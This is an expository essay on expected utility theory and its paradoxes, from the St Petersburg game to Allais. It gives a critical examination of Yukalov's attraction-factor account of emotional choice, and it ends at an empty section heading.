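# Allais, Ellsberg and related violations of expected utility theory, and whether emotion can explain them

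## Expected utility theory and what it forbids

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It covers any decision whose outcome is uncertain, such as whether to insure a cargo, buy a house before an election, or bet on a coin toss. In the theory, a person assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability under each option, and picks the option with the largest total. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have used the theory to predict what people do and to tell them what they ought to do.

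Since the early 1950s, researchers have collected problems in which many people choose in ways that no assignment of utilities can reproduce. The best known are named after Maurice Allais, an economist, and Daniel Ellsberg. Three others (the common-ratio effect, the disjunction effect and preference reversal) have also been studied extensively. Some researchers trace these choices to feelings about the options, such as dread of ending up with nothing or unease about unknown odds. The physicist V. I. Yukalov and colleagues give the most explicit version of this explanation, with an "attraction factor" that raises or lowers the share of people who choose an option. Judging such explanations requires knowing what the theory permits, which is more than people often suppose.

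### Lotteries, money and utility

A lottery is a list of possible payoffs with their probabilities, written {payoff, probability | payoff, probability}. A coin toss for $100 is {$100, 0.5 | $0, 0.5}, and a sure $40 is the trivial lottery {$40, 1}. The toss has an expected payoff of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, so a person who cared only about average winnings would choose it over the $40. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its utility, u, before averaging. Suppose u is the square root of the payoff. Then the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the sure $40 has √40 ≈ 6.3, and the person takes the $40. This person would prefer any sure sum above $25 to the toss.

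Machina's *Choice Under Uncertainty* (1990) recounts that Pascal, Fermat and the other mathematicians who developed probability theory in the 17th century valued gambles by their expected money. In September 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described a problem with this method, using a die game, in a letter to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort. Gabriel Cramer of Geneva simplified the game in 1728 to one in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The other player receives 1 ducat if heads first comes on toss 1, 2 ducats if on toss 2, 4 if on toss 3, and so on. The chance that heads first comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected money, and the sum is infinite. Yet Nicolas wrote that nobody of good sense would give even 20 coins to play.

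His cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954). Daniel began with a very poor man who gets a ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal chances. He thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The odds and the prize are the same for both men, so the money must be worth different amounts to each. Daniel proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. On that rule the coin game is worth exactly 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, about 4 to someone with 100 and about 6 to someone with 1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the game is named after the journal that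 printed the paper, that of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Petersburg.

Cramer had reached much the same idea a decade earlier. Using the square root as utility, he valued the game at just under 3 ducats. When he instead assumed that money beyond 2²⁴ ducats adds no utility, he valued it at 13. The cap is the more general solution, because only a bounded utility function gives every game of this kind a finite expected utility. Under Daniel's logarithmic utility, the expected utility is still infinite if the prizes grow fast enough, for example if the game pays 2 to the power 2ⁿ ducats when the first heads comes on toss n.

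Nicolas was not persuaded. In 1732 he replied to Daniel that the theory was ingenious but "does not solve the knot of the problem" (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated by Richard Pulskamp, 2013). One of his complaints was that he had wanted the fair price of the game, not its worth to someone with a particular amount of wealth. He thought people refuse to pay 20 coins because they treat the tiny chance of a huge prize as no chance at all, and by ignoring the improbable tosses he arrived at a price of 2 or 2½ coins. Expected utility theory follows Daniel, who adjusted the payoffs, and takes probabilities at face value. Nicolas's idea of adjusting the probabilities came back in the 20th century as probability weighting, the proposal that people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The attraction-factor account interprets the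 game in yet another way.

### The axioms

Daniel Bernoulli simply proposed a formula. In the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked what conditions a person's preferences must meet for some such formula to fit them. The modern statement has four conditions.

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
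2. Transitivity: a person who finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, finds L at least as good as N.
3. Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.

The fourth does most of the work. Write L ≽ M for "L is at least as good as M", and pL + (1 − p)N for the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Then for all lotteries L, M and N, and every p above 0 and below 1:

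L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N

Anyone who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility for some function u, and anyone who ranks lotteries that way meets all four. The construction is short. Give the best payoff utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity there is, for each payoff in between, some probability of winning the best rather than the worst that the person finds exactly as good as that payoff for sure, and this probability is the payoff's utility. Independence then permits swapping the gamble for the payoff inside any larger lottery. Every lottery boils down to a single chance at the best prize, and the person wants that chance as large as possible. (The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the degree on a thermometer.)

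Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. Their proof mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries, which assumes that replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one makes no difference. The omission confused readers for years. Jacob Marschak and John Nash were the first to state the condition explicitly in print, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) trace this history in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*.

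The usual defence of independence, as Machina sets it out, uses a coin flip. Suppose tails gives you N whatever you do, and heads gives you L or M, whichever you named before the flip. If tails comes up, your choice does not matter. If heads comes up, you face a choice between L and M, so you should name the one you would have picked anyway. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made a related point about complementary goods. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right shoe, but the branches of a lottery exclude each other, so nobody ever holds L and N together and N should not affect the value of L.

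The person with square-root utility prefers $40 to the toss for $100. If both options are mixed half-and-half with a sure $20, the choice becomes {$40, 0.5 | $20, 0.5} or {$100, 0.25 | $20, 0.5 | $0, 0.25}, with expected utilities of about 5.4 and 4.7. Mixing halves the gap in expected utility but cannot reverse the preference.

A picture that Machina uses makes the restriction visible. Fix three payoffs, say $0, $40 and $100. Any lottery over them is a point in a triangle, with the probability of the worst payoff measured across and that of the best measured up, and the middle payoff taking whatever probability is left. Join up the points that a person finds equally good and the result is an indifference line. Now suppose the person is indifferent between L and M, written L ~ M. Independence gives:

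- Straight: pL + (1 − p)M ~ pM + (1 − p)M = M, so every point between L and M is as good as M.
- Parallel: pL + (1 − p)N ~ pM + (1 − p)N, and the step between these two points is p(L − M), which has the same direction as L − M.

The slope of the lines is [u(40) − u(0)] / [u(100) − u(40)], about 1.7 for the square-root person. A person who cared only about expected money would have a slope of 40/60, or about 0.67. Steeper lines mean more caution. Each person's slope is the same across the whole triangle.

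### When nobody knows the probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory from gambles with known odds, such as coin tosses and dice rolls, to events without them, such as elections. He did so in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954 (second edition, Savage 1972). His framework consists of states of the world, consequences for the person, and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and wastes the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first leaves a saucer to wash in either state. This description includes no probabilities, but Savage derived them from the person's preferences. He showed that someone whose preferences among acts satisfy his postulates behaves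 as if they hold definite personal probabilities and maximise expected utility with them.

Savage's postulate corresponding to independence grew out of what he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election will affect its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy now, without waiting for the result. In general, someone who would prefer an option if they knew an event would happen, and also if they knew it would not, must prefer that option when they do not know whether it will happen.

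Savage thought this too loose to serve as an axiom because it refers to what a person would prefer after learning something, so he wrote a version that refers only to acts. If two acts have the same consequences whenever event B does not happen, the preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are, however good or bad. The shared consequences correspond to N in the independence axiom, and Fishburn and Wakker show that the two conditions are equivalent when the probabilities are known. Ellsberg's urns, which offer a choice between bets with known odds and bets with unknown odds, test this postulate. Experiments on the disjunction effect come close to testing the businessman's reasoning itself.

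### Advice or description

Savage distinguished an "empirical" reading of his postulates, on which they predict how people behave, from a "normative" one, on which they are a standard of consistency. He said that only the normative reading mattered directly to him, and he meant to use the postulates to check his own decisions. Logic can be read in the same two ways. It is a crude description of how people think, since they often fail to believe what follows from their beliefs, but nobody concludes from this that logic is wrong.

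A reliable violation counts against expected utility theory as a description of choice, and a feeling that produces the violation is a variable the theory left out. The violation alone does not show that the theory is bad advice, because the person may have made a mistake, as people do in arithmetic. One also has to ask whether the feeling was a good reason for the choice. Savage conceded that he could not refute someone who knowingly broke the postulates and preferred his own taste to "a theory arbitrarily concocted". He could only report that when he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as when he caught himself in a contradiction. Economists were less careful to separate advice from description. Machina observes that the coin-flip argument, which is about what one should do, played a key part in persuading them that the theory describes what people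 do.

Recent experiments have asked people whether they break the axioms by mistake or on purpose. In Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), *When Choices Are Mistakes*, subjects first reported, with money at stake, which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose among lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. A later experiment, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), found reason to worry that this design was biased, and nearly 70% of the violations that its experimenters could classify clearly were intentional. They could classify about half the participants unambiguously. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke one only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose. Neither experiment settles what rationality requires, but the second makes it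 hard to dismiss violations in general as carelessness.

### Choices that no utility function fits

A "paradox" in this field is a pair of choices, each common and each sensible enough on its face, that no utility function can fit together. The St Petersburg game is a paradox only for expected money, because a suitable u disposes of it. The later ones are paradoxes for expected utility itself, and the proof is usually a few lines of algebra. Suppose someone takes the sure $40 over the toss for $100, but after the mixing with $20 picks the riskier lottery. The first choice requires

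u(40) > 0.5u(100) + 0.5u(0)

and the second requires

0.25u(100) + 0.5u(20) + 0.25u(0) > 0.5u(40) + 0.5u(20).

Subtracting 0.5u(20) from both sides of the second inequality and doubling the result gives the first inequality with its sign reversed. So no values of u satisfy both, whatever the person's tastes in money.

Experiments often report only the share of people choosing each option. When the same people answer both questions, we can still use these shares to calculate the minimum share who made a given combination of choices. If 80% choose the safe option in one pair and 80% choose the risky option in the other, at least 60% must have done both.

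Expected utility theory allows people to dislike risk or to love it. A person whose u flattens out as money grows will always prefer the expected value of a gamble to the gamble itself, which is what economists mean by risk aversion, and this preference obeys every axiom. Daniel Bernoulli considered a merchant with 10,000 rubles of goods at sea, a 5% chance of losing the ship, and an insurer who charges 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500 rubles, but on the logarithmic rule the merchant should still insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and should decline if it is above. Both decisions are consistent with the theory, which leaves the degree of caution to the person. Milton Friedman and Savage showed that one person can buy both insurance and lottery tickets if u flattens at low wealth and steepens at high wealth.

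Expected utility theory rules out caution that changes with features the options share. The person in the algebra above chose cautiously between the two original options but took the risk once the same $20 branch was added to both. A steady fear of risk cannot explain this switch, because u already includes that fear. An explanation based on emotion has to show why the feeling affects one choice more than the other.

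## The attraction-factor account of emotional choice

Yukalov and his colleagues change what a theory of choice predicts. Expected utility theory picks out the option that a given person should take. Their account gives the share of a group that will take each option, and feelings enter as a correction to that share. Yukalov (2023), in *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence*, set the account out in a long review, and Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, restated it more briefly. The central formula is

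p(A) = f(A) + q(A)

Here p(A), the behavioural probability, is the predicted share of people who choose option A. The utility factor f(A) is the share who would choose A on its usefulness alone. The attraction factor q(A) is the amount by which feelings raise or lower that share. If 44% of a group would take the sure $40 over the toss for $100 on usefulness alone, and the appeal of certainty adds 25 percentage points, the predicted share is 69%.

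Yukalov and Yukalova work with the share of people who choose each option, because people facing the same options always split, and one person may choose differently on another day. They attribute this variation to noise in the brain's neural networks. In their terms, a group prefers A to B when p(A) is larger than p(B). This is a looser notion of preference than the one in the axioms, which constrain a single person's choices. If most people choose A over B in one problem and D over C in another, the account can explain both majorities, but it does not predict how many people belong to both.

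Yukalov and Yukalova give three reasons for adding the rational term f and the emotional term q rather than combining them in some other way. First, psychologists generally describe emotion and reasoning as adding to each other. Second, the brain handles emotion mainly in the limbic system and reasoning mainly in the prefrontal cortex, so the two go on separately. Third, the formula has to return the rational share f when feelings vanish. With q = 0, the sum f + q equals f, whereas the product f × q equals 0.

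The argument about vanishing feelings rules out only the simple product f × q, because f × (1 + q) also equals f when q is 0. The argument from the brain is weak too, because processes in different brain areas can combine in many ways. Yukalov himself cites neuroscientists who deny that the areas behind complex emotional behaviour are specifically emotional or cognitive. Addition is the simplest assumption, and the review adopts it as an axiom.

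### The utility factor

To calculate f, Yukalov starts from a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Give every option a weight, and the chance that someone chooses an option is its weight divided by the total weight. With expected utility U as the weight, this gives a first guess, f₀(A) = U(A)/ΣU. He then looks for the shares f that depart least from the guess while keeping the average utility, ΣfU, at some fixed finite value. His measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler information, Σf ln(f/f₀). Minimising it, with one multiplier (α) to make the shares add up to 1 and another (β) to hold the average utility fixed, gives

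ln(f/f₀) + 1 = α + βU

so f is proportional to f₀ × exp(βU), or with Luce's weights put in,

f(A) = U(A) exp(βU(A)) / ΣU exp(βU)

β, which Yukalov calls the belief parameter, stands for people's confidence that the decision problem is fair and that they have understood it. As β grows without limit, everyone chooses the option with the highest expected utility, as in the standard theory. When β is 0, f is the option's share of the total expected utility. Most applications set β to 0 and use the amount of money as its utility. The toss for $100 then has an expected utility of 50 and the sure $40 has 40, so their utility factors are 50/90 ≈ 0.56 and 40/90 ≈ 0.44.

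If the expected utilities are negative, the weight is 1/|U|, and the smaller expected loss gets the larger share:

f(A) = |U(A)|⁻¹ exp(−β|U(A)|) / Σ|U|⁻¹ exp(−β|U|)

In a choice between an 80% chance of losing $4 and a sure loss of $3, the expected losses are $3.20 and $3, and the utility factors at β = 0 are 0.48 and 0.52. When one option has a positive expected utility and the other a negative one, Yukalov (2022, *Quantification of emotions in decision making*) adds just enough wealth to both that neither expected utility is below zero.

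The difficulty this adjustment reveals is that f depends on the zero of the utility scale, which is arbitrary in expected utility theory. Adding $100 to every payoff in the example raises the expected utilities of the toss and the sure sum to 150 and 140, and moves their utility factors from 0.56 and 0.44 to 0.52 and 0.48.

It is also hard to see f as the behaviour of a rational group. If everyone valued money linearly and maximised expected utility, they would all take the toss. But at β = 0, f predicts that 44% choose the option they value less, even before the model accounts for emotion. The attraction factor q then captures whatever f misses, including ordinary risk aversion. If 75% of a group took the sure $40, q would be +0.31 with money as utility but +0.19 with the square root of money, for the same choices.

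### The quarter law

The shares p and the shares f each add up to 1, so the attraction factors q = p − f must add up to 0. Any share that one option gains through feelings comes from the others. With two options, the attraction factors are equal in size and opposite in sign. Since p(A) lies between 0 and 1, q(A) must lie between −f(A) and 1 − f(A).

Feelings vary between people and from day to day, so Yukalov estimates a typical value for the attraction factor q. For an attractive option, q lies between 0 and 1 − f, and he takes the midpoint, (1 − f)/2. For an unattractive option, q lies between −f and 0, with midpoint −f/2. The utility factor f lies between 0 and 1, so he also sets it at its midpoint, 1/2. This gives a q of +1/4 for the attractive option and −1/4 for the unattractive one, which he calls the quarter law.

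The law is a convention for guessing a number when you know only its range, although Yukalov presents it as a theorem. Its derivation uses nothing about emotion, so the same steps would give ±1/4 for the effect of habit, misreading the question, or anything else we might add to a share. So only data can support the law, and a good fit would not by itself show that the correction is emotional.

The derivation also does not use the actual value of f, which anyone applying the law knows. Using that value instead of 1/2 gives q = (1 − f)/2 for the attractive one of two options. The two versions agree when f is close to 1/2, as it is in the lotteries from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on which Yukalov first tries the law, but they disagree elsewhere. For an attractive option with f = 0.8, the quarter law gives a share of 1.05, which Yukalov cuts to 1, while the midpoint of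 the actual range gives 0.9.

For more than two options, he ranks them by attractiveness, assumes that the attraction factor q falls by equal steps from each option to the next, and keeps the average absolute value of q at 1/4. Three options then have factors of Δ, 0 and −Δ. Their average absolute value is 2Δ/3, so Δ = 3/8. The same method gives 3/8, 1/8, −1/8 and −3/8 for four options.

These values can produce negative shares of people, which the account's own rules forbid. If three options are equally useful, each has f = 1/3, and the least attractive one gets 1/3 − 3/8 ≈ −0.04. With four equally useful options, it gets −1/8. Setting a negative share to 0 makes the shares add up to more than 1. The problem comes from assuming that f is 1/2, which is exactly the average for two options but too high for three or more.

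In an earlier paper, *Quantum Probabilities as Behavioral Probabilities* (2017), Yukalov and the physicist Didier Sornette reached the same number differently. They assumed that q is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and stated that its average size is then 1/4. The average size is actually 1/2, and 1/4 is only what the positive half contributes. They sensibly cautioned that they expected q to be small when one option is plainly better, and larger than 1/4 when the choice is very uncertain.

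### Which option is more attractive

The quarter law gives the size of the correction but not its direction. For lotteries with stated payoffs and probabilities, Yukalov decides the direction with a formula that he calls the lottery quality:

Q(L) = Σ u(x) × 30^(probability of x)

The lottery with the higher quality Q gets an attraction factor of +0.25, and the other gets −0.25. Yukalov lets quality grow in proportion to the payoff but exponentially with its probability, based on a claim in neuroscience that people pay most attention to probabilities when choosing.

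The base of 30 comes from an imagined series of choices. Compare a payoff u that has probability 3/4 with a payoff ten times as large and a tenth as likely, so that the expected utilities are equal. Yukalov takes 3/4 to represent "highly certain", as the midpoint between 1/2 and 1. He argues that people prefer the more certain lottery when the scaling is small and are drawn to the bigger prize once it is about tenfold. At the switching point the two qualities are equal. Writing b for the unknown base,

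u × b^0.75 = 10u × b^0.075

so b^0.675 = 10, and b = 10^(1/0.675) ≈ 30.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems include one that shows the whole method at work. One lottery is {2.5, 0.33 | 2.4, 0.66 | 0, 0.01}, and the alternative is 2.4 for sure. The expected utilities are 2.409 and 2.4, which gives utility factors of 0.501 and 0.499. The quality of the risky lottery has two parts, since the payoff of 0 contributes nothing:

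- 2.5 × 30^0.33 = 2.5 × 3.07 ≈ 7.7
- 2.4 × 30^0.66 = 2.4 × 9.44 ≈ 22.7

The risky lottery's quality is about 30.3, against 2.4 × 30 = 72 for the sure payoff. The sure payoff is more attractive, and the predicted shares are 25% for the lottery and 75% for the sure payoff. In the experiment, 18% chose the lottery and 82% chose the sure payoff.

The same formula predicts that people will be cautious about gains and take risks with losses. For an 80% chance of losing $4, Q is −4 × 30^0.8 ≈ −60.8, and for a sure loss of $3 it is −90. The gamble has the higher quality, so the account predicts that 73% will take it although its expected loss is larger. If two lotteries have equal quality, Yukalov subtracts the number of losses in each from the number of gains and treats the lottery with the higher result as more attractive. For example, a 25% chance of 6 has the same quality as a lottery with a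 25% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 2, but the second is treated as more attractive because it offers two gains instead of one.

The attraction factor depends only on the order of the two qualities, not on the gap between them. Kahneman and Tversky also offered {2.5, 0.33 | 0, 0.67} against {2.4, 0.34 | 0, 0.66}. The qualities are 7.68 and 7.63, and this small difference shifts the predicted choices of a quarter of the group, just as the gap between 72 and 30.3 does. The prediction can therefore depend heavily on the base. Had people switched at a twentyfold scaling instead of a tenfold one, the base would be 67, the order would reverse, and the predicted share for the first lottery would fall from 75% to 25%. With money as utility, multiplying every payoff by 1,000 changes neither f nor the order of the qualities, so the account predicts the same split for small stakes as for large ones.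 Yukalov warns that the formula may work less well for lotteries whose utility factors are far apart.

Many problems describe their options in words or leave out the probabilities, so somebody has to judge which option feels better. Yukalov and Sornette (2009), in *Physics of risk and uncertainty in quantum decision making*, proposed that an option is more attractive if it offers a more certain gain or a less certain loss, and that acting is more attractive when people know the circumstances and holding back is more attractive when they do not. The 2023 review emphasises two general principles, a dislike of uncertainty and a liking for cooperation. Yukalov compares the first to the fear that keeps a rabbit still in front of a boa and attributes the second to the evolution of human groups.

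Yukalov's example for cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In an experiment by Tversky and Eldar Shafir with 80 subjects, 3% cooperated when they knew the other player had betrayed them, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know what the other had done. Yukalov averages the two known cases to get a utility factor of 0.095, adds 0.25 because cooperation is attractive, and predicts that about 35% will cooperate when they do not know.

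The match is close, but the utility factor here comes from the choices people made when they knew the other player's move, not from payoffs. Those people presumably liked cooperation too, yet the calculation treats their choices as purely rational and attributes a liking for cooperation only to people who did not know the move. To explain the 37%, one would have to say why uncertainty about the move brings out that liking. The verbal principles do not settle this, and they can also conflict within a single problem, so someone has to decide which applies, ideally before seeing the data.

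### A paradox without emotion

Yukalov sorts the paradoxes of expected utility theory by how much of this method is required to explain them. The utility factor alone explains some, because feelings play no important part in them, and his main example is the St Petersburg game. The Allais problem also requires the attraction factor, but because its options are lotteries, Q can determine the factor's signs. Ellsberg's urns and the disjunction effect involve vaguer feelings, and for these he assigns the signs by verbal principles.

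Yukalov first treated the St Petersburg game in *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021). In this version the game ends at the first tails, which pays 2ᵏ units if it comes on toss k. Players buy tickets for a limited number of tosses and win nothing if tails never comes up. Every allowed toss adds 1 to the expected payoff, so a ticket for n tosses has an expected utility of n. A person who maximises expected money would always want a longer ticket, but real people want only a few tosses.

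The utility factor of the n-toss ticket is proportional to n × exp(βn). Because there are infinitely many tickets, the average utility is finite only if β is negative. The utility factor then rises with n until n = 1/|β| and falls after that, as the exponential decay outweighs the growth in n. If β is −0.25, for example, the most popular ticket is the one for four tosses. Yukalov interprets the negative sign as ordinary people's distrust of a promise of limitless winnings.

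He estimates the size of β by assuming that it roughly equals the standard deviation of the expected utilities across tickets. This gives the equation |β| = 1/(√2 sinh(|β|/2)), from which he concludes that β is of order one and that people will buy just a few tosses, as experiments have found. Solving the equation gives |β| ≈ 1.16, which makes a single toss the most popular ticket.

This explanation is odd because the sign of β comes from the need to keep an average finite, and Yukalov interprets it as disbelief only afterwards, without measuring anyone's trust. The earlier *How brains make decisions* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2014) required β to be zero or positive, because a more useful option should have a larger utility factor. A negative β violates that requirement. Expected utility theory can also easily account for distrust. If you doubt that the other player can pay more than some amount,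 you should cap the payoffs there, which makes the expected value of the game modest. Yukalov's calculation also leaves out the price of the ticket, although Nicolas Bernoulli's puzzle was about the price.

### From quantum theory to classical terms

Yukalov and Sornette originally derived the formula p = f + q from what they called quantum decision theory, which they developed from 2008 on. In quantum mechanics, a probability is the squared size of a complex number called an amplitude. If an outcome can come about in two ways, the amplitudes a and b are added before squaring, so the probability is |a|² + |b|² plus a cross term, called interference, that may be positive or negative. Yukalov and Sornette represented options, and the uncertain thoughts that accompany a choice, as vectors in an abstract space. They identified the ordinary part of the resulting probability with the utility factor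 and the cross terms with the attraction factor. They therefore wrote in 2017 that the form of the sum followed from the definition of quantum probability and was not an assumption. They also insisted that the mathematics could be useful even if the brain is not a quantum object.

The quantum formalism did not supply any numbers, though, as Luce's weights, the 1/4 and the signs all came from elsewhere. Yukalov acknowledges this in the 2023 review, writing that quantum theory has no rules for calculating the probabilities of decisions and that "fitting is not explanation". The 2022 paper had already rebuilt the account from axioms without quantum terms.

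Yukalov and Yukalova argue against quantum models of thought altogether. They write that the brain is a classical object, so a classical theory should be able to describe how it works. They add that a quantum model introduces wave functions, operators and many parameters, a few of which researchers can set only by fitting them to the experiments the model is supposed to explain.

The point about parameters is the stronger one. People can use quantum mathematics even if the brain is classical, just as they use differential equations for much more than the planetary motions they were first developed to describe. But without the quantum derivation, the sum is supported only by the three reasons from psychology, the brain and the limiting case, which are much less compelling than a proof.

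The scheme is also proposed as a design for "affective" artificial intelligence, meaning machines that imitate how people with emotions decide. A designer would store general principles, such as dislike of uncertainty, in the machine's memory and have it calculate Q whenever the options are lotteries. In the 2026 paper, the agents, which may be people, neurons or the nodes of an AI system, form a network and exchange information about their choices. Each agent's attraction factor shrinks exponentially as the agent accumulates information from the others. In the simulations, feelings usually fade to nothing among agents with a long memory and persist in weaker form among those that remember only the last step.

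### The case against rival theories

Yukalov and his co-authors have repeatedly criticized non-expected utility theories, which replace expected utility with another formula. The best known is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which values gains and losses instead of total wealth and uses probability weighting. According to Yukalov and Yukalova, such theories need parameters fitted to each case and have "no predictive power".

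This is partly right, since a theory with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of choices after the fact. But researchers can estimate the parameters on one set of choices and test the theory's predictions on another. The attraction account also has adjustable parts, such as the base of 30, the zero of the utility scale, the value of β and the choice of verbal principle. The numbers mostly stay fixed from one problem to the next, which is an advantage because it makes wrong predictions easy to spot.

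Yukalov and Sornette often add that Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal "proved" that no non-expected utility theory can explain all the paradoxes. Safra and Segal's *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (2008) shows something narrower. It builds on a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who maximise expected utility. Rabin proved that if such a person, however rich or poor, would turn down a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $110, they must also turn down a toss that loses $1,000 or wins any sum, which is absurd. Safra and Segal extended this kind of argument to general non-expected utility theories.

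So their result concerns only the problem of reconciling caution over small bets with sensible behaviour over large ones. It does not imply that these theories fail on the Allais problem or on Ellsberg's urns. In an earlier version, *Are Universal Preferences Possible?*, Safra and Segal suggested that the difficulty might come from an assumption about preferences that the theories share.

Rabin's small bet is awkward for the attraction account too. The toss has an expected payoff of $5, against $0 for turning it down, so with money as utility and β at 0 the utility factors are 1 and 0. The toss also has the higher quality, (110 − 100) × √30 ≈ 55 against 0, so the account predicts that everybody takes the bet. If we first add $1,000 of wealth to every payoff, both utility factors are about 0.5, the sure $1,000 has the higher quality, and the account predicts that only 25% do.

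## The Allais problem

Maurice Allais's best-known problem asks a person to choose twice. With payoffs in millions, the first choice is between

- A: {1, 1}, which is a million for certain
- B: {5, 0.10 | 1, 0.89 | 0, 0.01}

and the second is between

- C: {1, 0.11 | 0, 0.89}
- D: {5, 0.10 | 0, 0.90}

Many people choose A and then D, though no utility function is consistent with both choices. Each choice is easy to understand. A makes a person rich for certain, while B carries a 1% chance of getting nothing. In the second pair, the person will probably get nothing either way, 10% feels much like 11%, and 5 million is a lot more than 1 million.

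### The contradiction

Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

This contradicts the inequality for A over B, whatever the shape of u.

Both subtractions remove an 89% chance of a payoff that the two options share. A lottery with 100 numbered tickets makes this visible:

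| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Without the last column, A is identical to C and B to D. Both choices are then between 1 million on all eleven remaining tickets and 5 million on ten but nothing on one. Independence requires the same answer whatever the other 89 tickets pay. Economists call the Allais pattern the common-consequence effect, because the two choices differ only in the payoff that both options share on those 89 tickets.

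Expected utility theory permits choosing A. With u(0) set to 0, it requires u(5) < 1.1u(1), which means that the next four million add less than a tenth of the utility that the first million adds. Such a person must then choose C. In Machina's triangle, the steps from A to B and from C to D are the same, 0.01 across and 0.10 up, so both have a slope of 10. A person who chooses both A and D has indifference lines steeper than 10 near A's corner and flatter than 10 near the corner where winning nothing is likely. Economists say that such lines "fan out", whereas the theory requires them to be parallel.

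### What Allais and Savage made of it

Allais offered the problem as an argument about how a rational person should choose, not as a discovery about how people behave. In *The Allais paradox*, Mongin traces it to a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, where Savage, the economist Paul Samuelson and most of the other Americans defended expected utility theory against Allais and two French colleagues. Nearly everyone there agreed that the theory described real people badly, and only Milton Friedman made a sustained case that it described them well. Allais said the remaining question was whether a rational man should follow it.

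The conference proceedings do not mention the problem. Allais worked on it over the following summer, after his more abstract objections had failed to persuade his opponents, and published it in 1953. He argued that rationality requires only three things: a consistent ordering of the options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a preference for any lottery that stochastically dominates another. Someone who takes A and D can meet all three requirements. To go beyond them, he proposed looking at the choices of people who everybody agrees are rational, and he expected the very prudent among them to take A and D.

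Allais gave two reasons why they might. A prudent person may value certainty for its own sake when the sum is large, and may reasonably choose by average payoff when certainty is unavailable. He also thought that chances can complement each other, so that the value of an 11% chance of a million depends on whether the other 89% pays a million or nothing. This contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern, who held that the payoffs of a lottery, unlike a pair of shoes, cannot complement each other.

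Mongin thinks these reasons show that a rational person may choose A and D, but not that they must. The weaker claim was enough to answer Samuelson, who had claimed that the axioms follow from the notion of rationality itself.

*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reports that Allais put two choices of this kind to Savage during a lunch break at the conference, and that Savage's answers broke his own postulate. Savage described the episode in *The Foundations of Statistics* and admitted that he still felt drawn to those answers. But he had since imagined the outcomes being decided by drawing a ticket. If the ticket is one of the last 89, the choice makes no difference. If it is one of the first eleven, the two problems are the same, and he found that he would rather keep the sure sum than exchange it for ten chances in eleven of five times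 as much. So he switched from D to C, and wrote that in switching he had "corrected an error".

Dietrich and his co-authors defend this as reasoning that a person can really carry out, because Savage looks at the tickets and asks himself what he prefers, without assuming that rationality requires the postulate. However, the tickets only show that the two choices should match. Savage could equally have restored consistency by switching from A to B, and his own taste for the sure sum decided which choice he changed. An economist who sees someone take A and D therefore cannot tell which choice is the mistake, if either is. Allais could also object to the first step, because covering the last column hides the fact that A is safe on every ticket, which is what the prudent person likes about it.

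### Do the arguments change minds?

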